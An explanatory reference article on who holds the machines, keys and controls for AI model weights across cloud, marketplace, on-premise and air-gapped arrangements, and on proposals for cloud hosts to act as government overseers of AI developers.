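# Cloud-Hosted and On-Premise AI: Who Can Take Custody of Model Weights

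## What model weights are and what it means to hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. To run the model, software loads the weights onto suitable chips, turns a user's question into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. The weights are stored as files on a machine that someone owns, in a building that someone controls.

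Many commercial models run on hardware that their developers don't physically control. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up this control when they run their models on chips in other companies' data centres. Some customers would rather have the model in their own building, so that their data never leaves it. People disagree about where the weights should be kept, because anyone who can read the files can copy the model, and physical control of the machine is enough to switch it off.

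### The files, their copies and their size

A model's weights are numbers that determine how it behaves. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, describes them as numerical values learned in pursuit of an objective the developer set. Weights are data rather than an ordinary program. A file in Safetensors, a format for storing weights, contains a simple header followed by raw numbers, with no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. To get answers from a weights file, a user also needs chips with enough memory, serving software that loads the numbers and runs requests through them, a description of the architecture (the layers and how they connect), and some small settings files, such as the table used to split text into word fragments called tokens.

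Most of what someone needs to use a copy of the weights is fairly easy to get. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two things they still need once they have the weights: computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Training costs far more. RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have since overtaken both, but people guard weights because making them costs so much more than using a copy.

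A copy of a model's weights is as good as the original because it contains the same numbers. It does not wear out, and it still works after the owner deletes the original. Jain and colleagues note that whoever extracts the weights can reuse the model, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. An owner cannot be sure of recovering every copy, because someone may have copied a drive before returning it. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

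The size of the files is simply the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. FAUN.dev's *What is a weight*, an informal explainer, gives 16 bits, which is two bytes, as the usual precision. The rule fits a model that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, has about 70 billion weights, and why-how's *What are 'weights' in an LLM?* puts its files at roughly 140 gigabytes. For a model with one trillion weights the sum is:

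- at two bytes each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- at one byte each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

(Developers get to one byte by rounding each number more coarsely, usually with a small loss of quality.)

Either version fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop, but running the model takes much more hardware. For the model to answer at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of this memory, a realistic figure for recent data-centre hardware, the two-byte version fills ten chips and the one-byte version five, with no room left for users' conversations. Someone could therefore carry the model out of a building by hand but would need to own or rent a large multi-chip server to use it. The model's size helps the defender a little, since RAND expects it to make unauthorised copying easier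 to monitor or prevent.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, contrasts weights with the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can isolate weights as a discrete digital object and keep them on a few secured servers, so it makes sense to ask who has custody of them.

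### Encryption, and where it stops

Security engineers distinguish between data stored on a drive, data in transit across a network and data in use on a processor. Weights pass through all three states whenever a service starts. The files are stored encrypted on a storage server. The serving machine fetches them over an encrypted connection, decrypts them and copies them into the memory of its chips. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, as Jain and colleagues describe, and the chips read them again on every pass through the model.

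Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but they must be decrypted before the model can run. Encryption makes the weights look like random numbers, and a chip can't produce useful output from them in that form. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls weights "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". A person with enough privileges on the running machine may therefore be able to read them, however good the encryption on the drives.

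Two methods try to close this gap. Confidential computing uses hardware that shields data from the machine's own operator during processing. The other method computes directly on the encrypted numbers, using forms of encryption that allow arithmetic on encrypted data. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, judged methods of the second kind still inefficient at the scale of large language models. In a more recent test, reported in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on a single data-centre chip. The test was run once, on a model for genetic data, and it encrypted the user's input but left the weights open to the server. It is at best a rough indication of how slowly a large language model would run with its weights hidden, but anything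 near that speed would be too slow for a chatbot.

A stored file that has been encrypted is useless without its key, a short secret number that is commonly 32 bytes long. A stranger can therefore store two terabytes of encrypted weights without much harm, provided the stranger cannot use the key. Managing keys means generating them and storing them where nobody can simply copy them, often inside a sealed device built for the purpose. It also means deciding which people and programs may use each key, logging every use, and replacing or destroying keys when necessary.

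A person can be allowed to use an encryption key without ever seeing it. A server in a cloud account can have the provider's key service decrypt a file if the account has permission. Whoever administers that account can therefore often get at the weights without having the key itself. Destroying every copy of a key makes all the files encrypted under it unreadable, including those on lost drives, but it doesn't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

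A user can hold a model's weights file without being able to read the weights. *Amulet* (2025) describes a research design for running a supplier's model on a user's own device. The user downloads the encrypted weights. A protected area of the device's processor proves to the supplier which software it is running (a step called attestation) and obtains the decryption key through that exchange. It decrypts the weights internally, then scrambles them before the device's ordinary graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic. If the protection holds, the user never sees the weights in readable form.

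### Four parts of custody

"Holding" a model can thus mean several things. In this reference, "custody" means a combination of four things. This division is the reference's own and does not come from any statute or technical standard.

Legal right means being entitled to use the weights and to permit or forbid others to use them. It can rest on contract, trade-secret law or possibly copyright. Physical possession means having the drives and chips on one's own premises. Decrypted access means being able to read or copy the weights in usable form. Operational control means being able to start, stop, update or restrict the running model.

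Each of the four can be in different hands, so four parties can all be said to "have" the same model. For example, a developer might license a medical model to a hospital and keep the rights to it. A data-centre company owns and houses the server but sees only encrypted drives. A specialist firm adapts the model to the hospital's records, and for that work it has the key and can read the weights. The hospital's own staff use a control panel to start and stop the model, choose the version and decide which doctors may use it, but they cannot export the files from the panel.

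In practice, holding one of these parts can bring some of another. The data-centre company can always cut the power, which is a crude form of operational control. Given time and skill, its technicians might also try to read the chips' memory while the model is running. On most machines, full administrative rights include decrypted access unless someone has deliberately separated the two. Each copy of the weights also has to be considered separately, since the developer in the example still has the original on its own servers. Between them, the developer and any host it uses hold all four parts for that copy.

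### Places, and who runs them

The usual terms mostly describe where the machines are. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, defines the cloud as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. A shared cloud here means a provider's infrastructure that runs many customers' work and uses software to keep each customer's work separate. This is roughly what Mell and Grance call a public cloud, which is open to the general public and is on the provider's premises. Dedicated servers are machines reserved for one customer. They may be in a provider's building, where the provider's staff look after the power, cooling and locks. On-premise means that the machines are in a building the customer controls.

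An air-gapped machine has no network connection to the outside, so someone has to carry the weights in by hand. Keating (2026) reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that in May 2025 OpenAI representatives, with an armed escort, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no link to the wider internet. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. People often use "air-gapped" in this looser sense, for a machine on a closed network. Venado is also a shared resource for researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, under an agreement announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*,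 so it is on-premise for Los Alamos but off-site for the other two.

Openly published weights are files that the developer lets anyone download. OpenAI has published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which users can run on their own premises, in a private cloud or through a hosting provider. A developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could remove the file. A licence may still restrict what users do with a public model, but RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of it. Disputes about custody are therefore almost entirely about weights that developers have not published.

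The terms "cloud" and "on-premise" describe little more than where the machine is. Even "private cloud" is less specific than it seems. Mell and Grance define it as infrastructure for the exclusive use of one organisation, which that organisation or a third party may own and operate, on or off the premises. Who administers the account that runs the model and who holds the keys matter as much as the machine's location.

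For a customer who wants control of model weights, who has administrator access to the server matters more than whether the server is on-premise. A bank may control little beyond the hardware of a server in its own basement if the supplier's engineers administer it remotely and the decryption key comes from the supplier's key service at each restart. If the server is instead in a provider's data centre, but the bank's staff administer it and the key is kept in a sealed device at the bank's head office, the bank gives up physical possession and keeps much of the other control. The provider still owns the machine that holds the decrypted weights.

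Different parties may seek different parts of custody. Courts or police may want a copy as evidence, or may only want a service to stop. Regulators are more likely to seek inspection or the power to order changes. Governments may try to keep weights inside their borders or secure a model for their own use. A failed developer's creditors want the legal right, because that is what they can sell. Customers want to keep running a model after its supplier withdraws it or goes out of business, so they need working files and permission to use them. A host already has the machine, and may claim a say over what runs on it when a bill goes unpaid or it suspects misuse. Thieves need only decrypted access, and the owner still has its own copy after a successful theft.

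## Who holds the machines, the keys and the controls in each arrangement

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud catalogues. The company running the model differs between catalogues, and sometimes between entries in the same catalogue. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company processes customers' data on Amazon Bedrock and on one of two Google offers. Anthropic processes the data for the other Google offer, for a separate product on Amazon's cloud and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

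On a cloud, the best clue to who has custody of the weights is who owns the account that holds them. An account is a set of storage, machines and permissions under one administrator, and other customers cannot enter it unless the administrator lets them in. The cloud company owns the hardware under every account, but the account's owner normally decides which copy of a model runs there, who may read the files and when to replace them.

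### When the developer runs the model on rented machines

A developer that rents a cluster (a large group of linked machines) copies its weights into its own account at the cloud company and runs the service there. The developer's staff start and update the model and can give themselves access to the weights. The cloud company physically holds the machines and could cut the power or close the account.

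Claude works this way in Microsoft's catalogue when a customer chooses "Hosted on Azure" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud). Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes this option as an Anthropic-operated service running on Azure infrastructure. Under the other option, "Hosted on Anthropic", the service runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic may still be renting those machines, as developers often do.

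The choice depends partly on the model. In late November 2026, Anthropic listed 18 Claude models for Foundry. All 18 ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and seven, including the newest Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, also ran on Azure. In Foundry, the Fable and Mythos models ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Amazon sells the Fable models through Bedrock, so their absence from Azure doesn't mean Anthropic refuses to let another company run them. Anthropic also said in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aims to offer the same models under both Foundry options over time.

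A customer can easily switch between the two options by creating a new deployment (its own named instance of the model), changing the name in its software and deleting the old one. Anthropic notes that the web address and sign-in stay the same if both deployments belong to the same Foundry resource. The address therefore doesn't reliably show where the weights are. Microsoft advertises the Azure option by pointing to the authentication, billing and data controls that customers already use. Those controls determine who may send requests to Claude, but they don't give the customer custody of the weights.

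Google sells Claude in two versions as well. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes an Anthropic-managed version, which runs on Google's cloud, and a Google-managed one. The Anthropic-managed version looks like another case of a developer running its model on rented machines.

### When the developer hands over a copy

On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the developer instead gives Amazon a copy of its model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in the deployment accounts. Customers' requests go to that copy.

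In programming, a deep copy is a complete duplicate rather than a link to the original, so Amazon's copy would presumably keep working if Anthropic deleted its own files. AWS mentions the developer's software here but doesn't name the weights. The software can't answer anything without them, so Amazon must have the weights too.

A developer that can't enter the account must ask Amazon to delete or repair Amazon's copy of the weights, or to find out who has opened it. Amazon's obligations then depend on the contract between the two companies. AWS's page doesn't give the terms of that contract, or say who holds the keys to the stored weights and which Amazon employees could use those keys. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" security model, with exceptions for particular AI models. That description covers customers' inputs and outputs, so it isn't a promise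 about weights.

AWS used to describe the accounts differently. An answer on its community forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, quotes documentation saying that each developer uploaded its models to its own "escrow account", and that a separate Bedrock account had permission to call them. "Escrow" suggests that a neutral third party holds something for two others, but AWS now describes the accounts as Amazon's. It isn't clear whether Amazon rebuilt the system or only rewrote the description.

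The evidence for Google is thinner. Its marketplace, Vertex AI, is now called Agent Platform in Google's documentation. Google Cloud describes the Claude models there as "fully managed and serverless", so the customer has no machines to look after, and Larbi and Nardini (2026), writing for Google, say that Google provides the managed infrastructure. Anthropic names Google as the data processor for the Google-managed version, a privacy-law term for whoever handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The term does not cover who may open the weights. Google's version resembles Bedrock in who handles the questions, but it is unknown whether Anthropic's staff can enter the account that holds the weights.

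Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment and sells them as "Azure Direct Models", which don't interact with any service that OpenAI operates. The same catalogue contains OpenAI models run by Microsoft and Claude models run by Anthropic. Microsoft's explanation is about customers' data and doesn't cover whether anyone at OpenAI can access the copy of the weights that Microsoft uses.

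Model retirement dates are further evidence of who has operational control. Anthropic notes that on marketplaces operated by the cloud company, that company sets the dates, which can differ from Anthropic's own. In Foundry, where Anthropic operates Claude, the models follow Anthropic's schedule. So a customer on Google's marketplace might keep an old Claude model longer than Anthropic's direct customers do, or lose it sooner.

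### Who can see what customers ask

Whoever runs a model can normally see how it is used. A developer that gives a cloud company a copy of its model cannot see users' questions unless the cloud company agrees to pass them back. Amazon and Anthropic changed their arrangement on this point in 2026.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers they had to opt into data sharing to use it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and outputs would go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For earlier models on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside Amazon's boundary. The security research firm Securosis objected in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that customers had chosen Bedrock precisely to keep their data away from model developers. It also found that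 the two companies' accounts differed. AWS wrote that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote in a support article that the data would be in the customer's AWS environment.

By November the rule had changed. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers of the Fable models to let Amazon keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may review them. Anthropic doesn't receive them. The old data-sharing setting still exists as a "legacy" mode, though AWS writes that it doesn't share content with developers "today". A customer who left the old setting in place has therefore given a permission that Amazon isn't using. Withdrawing it would be sensible, and AWS recommends moving to the new mode.

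Anthropic still has some influence over a copy of its model that it can't access. It allows access to the Fable models only with human review, which Amazon carries out. Customers who can't accept this may qualify for zero retention through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the data used for monitoring can then stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Despite the headline, AWS grants the exemption only to eligible customers.

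Who can see a customer's data in Microsoft's catalogue depends on the model. For Claude on Azure, Anthropic processes the prompts and stores flagged content on Azure for its own review. Records without prompts or answers, such as the scores from its safety filters, go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse and Microsoft employees may read what it flags, but OpenAI gets neither prompts nor answers. For some other models it hosts, Microsoft warns in *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* that the developer may receive the customer's contact details and amount of use. These details can show the developer that a hospital is a heavy user, but not what its doctors asked.

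### A model in the customer's own cloud account

A customer can run a model in its own cloud account without being able to open the model's files, so running it there doesn't necessarily give the customer custody. This can happen on Amazon's SageMaker, a service for building and running models.

AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI* explains to developers how selling a model on Amazon's marketplace works. The seller packs the model into a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. AWS encrypts the image and scans it for vulnerabilities. When a buyer launches the product, SageMaker runs it within the buyer's account, but the buyer can't download the image or the model's files, or access the machine it runs on. The seller can't see the buyer's data.

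The running model also has no network access, so the seller loses a supplier's usual means of remote control. The model can't call the seller's server to check that the buyer's licence is still valid, report usage or fetch a decryption key. If the seller encrypts files that its product creates in the buyer's account, AWS tells it to pack the keys in the same bundle as the software. Storing keys with the software is poor practice on a machine that the buyer can open, but it's tolerable here if Amazon really does keep the buyer out.

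AWS lists proprietary models for deployment through SageMaker from companies including Cohere, a Canadian developer, and LightOn, a French one. Under a self-hosted licence, the developer would instead give the customer the files to run on machines of the customer's choice. Without special hardware protection, the customer's administrators could then read and copy the weights. The developer would have to rely on the contract to set how many machines may run the model, whether the customer may adapt it, who may inspect the installation, and what happens to the files when the licence ends. The terms Cohere or LightOn would ask for on these points can't be inferred from their use of SageMaker, where Amazon's technical barriers provide much of the protection that a contract would otherwise have to provide.

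The "managed compute" option in the older version of Microsoft's Foundry portal leaves more to the customer. It puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines (software-defined computers that each run on part or all of a physical one), and the customer manages that infrastructure. Microsoft's privacy page for the portal doesn't state whether the customer's administrators can copy the weights off those machines. This option also carries more risk, because the model's own software might leak the customer's data. Microsoft doesn't scan every model in the catalogue for this and advises customers to put their deployments behind virtual networks.

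### Google's model in the customer's building

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs outside Google's data centres. Google offers it with or without an outside connection, in sizes from one server to hundreds of racks. Customers can buy the Nvidia systems for it from Google or from other sellers. One such seller, Cirrascale, advertises "frontier AI on your own infrastructure".

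Google's pages describe the hardware for the connected version in two ways. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says the customer deploys Gemini on "your own hardware", while the product's landing page, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, refers to "dedicated Google-managed hardware". Both can be true if the customer owns the machine and Google manages it. The customer's choice of machine is limited, because the product runs only on a configuration that Google has certified.

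Gemini runs on these servers in virtual machines that use confidential computing to keep the server's operator out. Staff send questions to the virtual machines and receive answers over the customer's local network, so the customer's data stays in the building. Google says confidential computing protects both the model weights and the customer's prompts, but this is Google's account of its own design, which may have flaws.

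The customer therefore physically possesses and probably owns a machine whose most valuable contents it isn't supposed to read. It can unplug the server but, if the protection holds, can't copy Gemini to another one. Google could keep control of the decryption key through attested key release, the kind of exchange the *Amulet* design uses. Google's public descriptions don't establish who holds the key or whether the model needs Google's permission each time it starts.

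The best available account of updates is *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a weak source because it is an anonymous repost of a press article. It quotes Driggers, of Cirrascale, as saying that the machine has to connect back to Google to load a new model, though the connection can be private. The article also claims that nobody on site can extract or inspect the weights. If Driggers is right, the customer decides when the machine connects, and Google decides which model it loads. A customer that refused to connect could presumably keep its old version for as long as the licence and the machine allowed.

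SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported that the air-gapped version of Gemini was generally available while the connected one was still in preview. Some organisations with strict security needs have signed up, and the article named GovTech Singapore and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The transfer of o3 to Los Alamos, with its armed escort and locked briefcases, ran from a first announcement in January 2025 to a working model in August. On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* said the model would be "o1 or another o-series model" and named Microsoft as OpenAI's partner. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network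 sometime between January and August. OpenAI's representatives brought the weights in May, according to Vox, and the laboratory announced on 28 August that o3 was running.

Venado runs on Nvidia GH200 Grace Hopper Superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to a graphics chip. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world at the time. OpenAI transferred weights to a computer the laboratory already had, whereas Google requires its customers to have a configuration it has certified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, referred to "o-series reasoning models" in its announcement of the same event, not to o3 alone (NNSA, 2025). It isn't clear whether OpenAI brought anything besides o3.

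Public accounts of the delivery describe the journey in detail but don't establish whether the files on Venado are encrypted while stored, who has the keys, whether the laboratory's administrators can copy the weights or whether OpenAI may demand them back. Because the network has no link to the internet, OpenAI can't send the machine a command to stop, install a new version or monitor the model's use from its own offices. It could do these things only with the laboratory's help or through people on the site. The use of Claude in military systems and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon raise similar questions about how much power a supplier keeps.

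OpenAI could accept this loss of control more easily at Los Alamos than at most places. A nuclear weapons laboratory has guards, cleared staff and long practice in keeping secrets, and the US government could punish an employee who stole the weights. A typical company that wanted to run o3 on its own premises would offer none of these protections. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence that developers would let other customers hold the weights of their best models.

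### Weights that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads openly published weights has everything except ownership of the rights, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, notes that the licences are often custom-made. They may limit commercial use, require the user to credit the developer or forbid using the model to train a competitor. These limits are legal rather than technical, so the files will still run for someone who ignores them.

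Whoever runs the model also takes over the work that a hosted service would do. According to Cooley, this includes controlling access, monitoring use, guarding against harmful content and fixing security flaws. They may also lose the supplier's promise to pay if the model's output infringes somebody's rights. A company that doesn't want this work can pay a hosting provider to run the published model, and the provider then holds the machine and usually the controls.

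AWS lists several ways to run DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or its smaller versions. Customers can use Bedrock, SageMaker or rented machines directly. In each case the model works independently of DeepSeek's data collection systems, so customers can use the weights without sending data to DeepSeek.

AWS also gives companies controls to block DeepSeek models across all their accounts. The controls work on models deployed through the Bedrock and SageMaker catalogues, but not on a copy that an employee has imported into Bedrock as a custom model or is running directly on a rented machine. Those copies have no catalogue entry to block, and the cloud's permission system treats an uploaded model file much like any other file.

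### A key to the data and a key to the weights

Cloud companies often advertise "customer-managed keys". These are normally keys to the customer's own data, and they give the customer less power over the model than one might expect from the phrase.

Suppose an insurer uses an OpenAI model on Azure and uploads a collection of old claims. Microsoft encrypts the stored claims with its own key by default. The insurer can add a second layer of encryption with a key that it manages. Microsoft's system then needs both keys to read the claims. If the insurer withdraws its key, nobody can read the stored claims, including Microsoft.

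The withdrawal has no effect on the OpenAI model. The weights were never encrypted with the insurer's key, so Microsoft can keep running them for everyone else. On a shared service, a customer whose key could lock the weights would be able to shut out all the other customers. A customer who wanted such a key would need a separate copy of the model, and the developer would have to agree.

The insurer's key also doesn't hide claims from the model, because the system decrypts each claim before the model processes it, just as it decrypts the weights before running the model. Customer-managed keys protect stored files and let the customer cut off future access to them.

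The customer and the provider share control of a fine-tuned model. The insurer might train a model on its old claims to sort new ones, producing new weights, or changes to the original weights, that come partly from its own data. According to Microsoft's documentation for the older Foundry portal, a customer can add its own encryption key to such a model and delete the model at any time, but can't download it. The insurer can therefore lock Microsoft out of its fine-tuned model but can't move the model to another provider.

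However, Microsoft describes fine-tuned OpenAI models as encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", meaning when nobody is running them. The insurer should therefore ask whether withdrawing its key would shut down a running copy at once or let it keep working until the next restart. The answer matters most to a customer that wants to use the key to stop the model in an emergency.

A key to the weights themselves would give its holder far more power. The holder could prevent new instances of the model from starting for every customer who depended on that copy, and might also be able to copy the model. Developers have good reason not to give customers such a key, and the words "you control the keys" don't necessarily mean that a customer has one.

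### The six arrangements compared

The table covers only the copy of the weights that serves the customer, not the developer's original. An asterisk marks an entry that the companies haven't stated outright but that follows from how the arrangement works. "Not established" marks a point that their public descriptions leave open.

| Arrangement | Owns the machine | Holds the keys to the weights | Can read decrypted weights | Can stop the model | Can update it | Can see its use |
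|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's rented cluster (Claude hosted on Azure) | Microsoft | Not established | Anthropic\*; Microsoft not established | Anthropic; Microsoft\* | Anthropic | Customer and Anthropic; Microsoft not established |
| Cloud marketplace (Claude on Amazon Bedrock) | Amazon | Not established | Amazon's systems\*; its staff not established; Anthropic can't enter the account | Amazon | Amazon, with new files from Anthropic\* | Customer; Amazon for some models; not Anthropic |
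| Customer's own cloud account (a seller's model on SageMaker) | Amazon | Not established | Amazon's systems\*; not the buyer | Buyer\*; Amazon\* | Buyer, by installing the seller's new version\* | Buyer; not the seller; Amazon not established |
| Supplier's system on the customer's premises (Gemini) | Customer, if it buys the system | Not established | Nobody on site, by design; Google not established | Customer\*; Google not established | Google supplies new versions, according to a reseller | Customer; Google not established |
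| Air-gapped government site (o3 at Los Alamos) | US government\* | Not established | Not established | Laboratory\* | Laboratory, with new files from OpenAI\* | Laboratory\*; OpenAI not from outside\* |
| Openly published weights | Whoever runs the copy, or its host | Whoever runs the copy, if it is encrypted\* | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy; its host\* | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; not the developer\* |

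Public documents don't show who holds the keys to the weights in any of the five arrangements with unpublished weights. Cloud companies publish a good deal about the keys to customers' data because customers ask about them before they buy. The keys to the weights are between the cloud company and the developer, and both may want to keep the details private for security. So an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic could make Amazon's copy of Claude unusable by withdrawing a key, or whether Google could do the same to a server in Singapore. A customer whose work depends on the model would have to get the answer in its contract.

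## The case for large clouds with hosting providers as overseers

A company that hosts someone else's AI model already has the machines, the billing records and the power to cut the customer off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use these to oversee AI. Banks have to establish who their customers are and act against illicit payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities. Large hosting providers would have similar duties when serving the companies that build and run the most capable AI systems. Governments learn about those systems largely from the developers' own reports, and developers may have reasons to hide unwelcome results. A host could give governments a second account to compare with those reports.

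A hosting provider can only oversee models that it hosts, so anyone who accepts the proposal has a reason to prefer that the most capable models run in large commercial data centres, on machines that the developer doesn't own. The proposal itself doesn't require developers to keep their weights in a cloud.

The duties would fall on companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips for customers to use as they like. Heim and colleagues leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model. Under this definition, Amazon would have duties when it rents a cluster to a developer, but not when it sells access to its own copy of Claude through Bedrock. Heim and colleagues add that the same methods could help if regulators wanted to cover such services too.

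### Why start with the chips

Chips are easier to control than files. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. A government can also keep physical chips from someone much more easily than copied files. Chips and the hours they run are easy to count, and few companies make the best chips or own data centres large enough to train the leading models.

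The proposal also relies on existing relationships. A host has its customers' names and payment details, and it measures their use to bill them. One host usually serves several AI developers, so a regulator could deal with a handful of hosts. The regulator could also ignore most of the hosts' customers, because they never rent enough chips to matter.

Heim, Fist and colleagues illustrate the scale with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. They estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34% of their top speed. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the sum is:

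60,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

That is more than the threshold, and closer to 40,000 chips would be enough. Either number would be easy to notice. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. As calculated earlier, a model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of ten recent ones. The argument from visible hardware is therefore strong for training and for services with millions of users, but weak for a single copy of the weights.

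### What the four roles would require

Hosts already do part of the work of a "securer". They guard the buildings, update the machines' built-in software, separate customers from one another and defend the network. Customers are responsible for their own staff, data and access rules. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures together stop most opportunistic attackers but are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed groups. They want governments to consider stricter security standards for hosts of the most capable models, like those the US already has for health and defence data. The standards would protect training data and algorithms as well as weights.

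A host acting as a "record keeper" would keep information it mostly collects already: who the customer is, which chips they rented and for how long. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use these records to trace a model to the people who built or ran it. In aggregate, the records would also show a government how much computing power goes into AI and who gets it. The host would normally disclose details only when a law or warrant required it, though a government might want automatic reports of very large training runs. The paper calls this role highly feasible. The main weakness is verifying identity, because a customer can give a false name and address much more easily than they can falsify the number of chips they rented.

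A host acting as a "verifier" would have to check its customers actively. It would begin with identity, which for the largest customers could mean finding out who ultimately owns the company, as banks do with risky clients. The customer would then declare how it intended to use the chips. The host would compare the declaration with the amount of computing used and with signs of whether the customer was training a model or serving one, and it would follow up any mismatch. In research tests, software has told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but the authors warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. They also think a host couldn't check which model was running or which data had gone into it without looking at the customer's code and data, and they reject that kind of access.

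A host acting as an "enforcer" would refuse or withdraw access to chips. In the simplest version, a developer would have to show the host proof that it had notified the government before starting a training run above the threshold. The host could also slow a workload during an investigation, stop that workload alone, or close the whole account. Hosts can close accounts with existing technology, but blocking one model without affecting the customer's other work needs new technology to identify the model.

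The law is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the technology. Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority in 2024 that required a host to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later cause harm, and existing powers didn't cover domestic developers. New legislation would have to settle when a developer may lose access, who decides and how the developer can appeal. Meanwhile, hosts could act under their own terms of service, and Heim and colleagues encourage them to add conditions on safe AI development. A developer would then depend on the host's judgement, with no regulator involved.

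### What became law

The closest US proposal came in January 2024 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department could also have restricted access for particular foreign persons or countries, according to the law firm Blank Rome's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. Hosts would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This duty depended on the host's "knowledge", which, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, included being aware that such training was highly probable, so a host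 couldn't have avoided the duty by refusing to look.

The proposal covered more foreign customers than Heim and colleagues wanted, including those renting a single small machine. They report criticism that such broad coverage would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and US competitiveness. The proposal also left out American developers, whom they wanted to include above a high threshold.

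The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, as Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) records. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports. The proposal also relied on an order from the end of his first term. There is no sign that Commerce finalized the proposal, and it isn't clear whether the department formally withdrew it.

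In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which is best known for worldwide licences on advanced chips but also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A US developer could have needed an export licence to copy such a model to a data centre abroad. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), officials would have considered the destination, the amount of computing power or the model's performance, and the security measures the recipient accepted.

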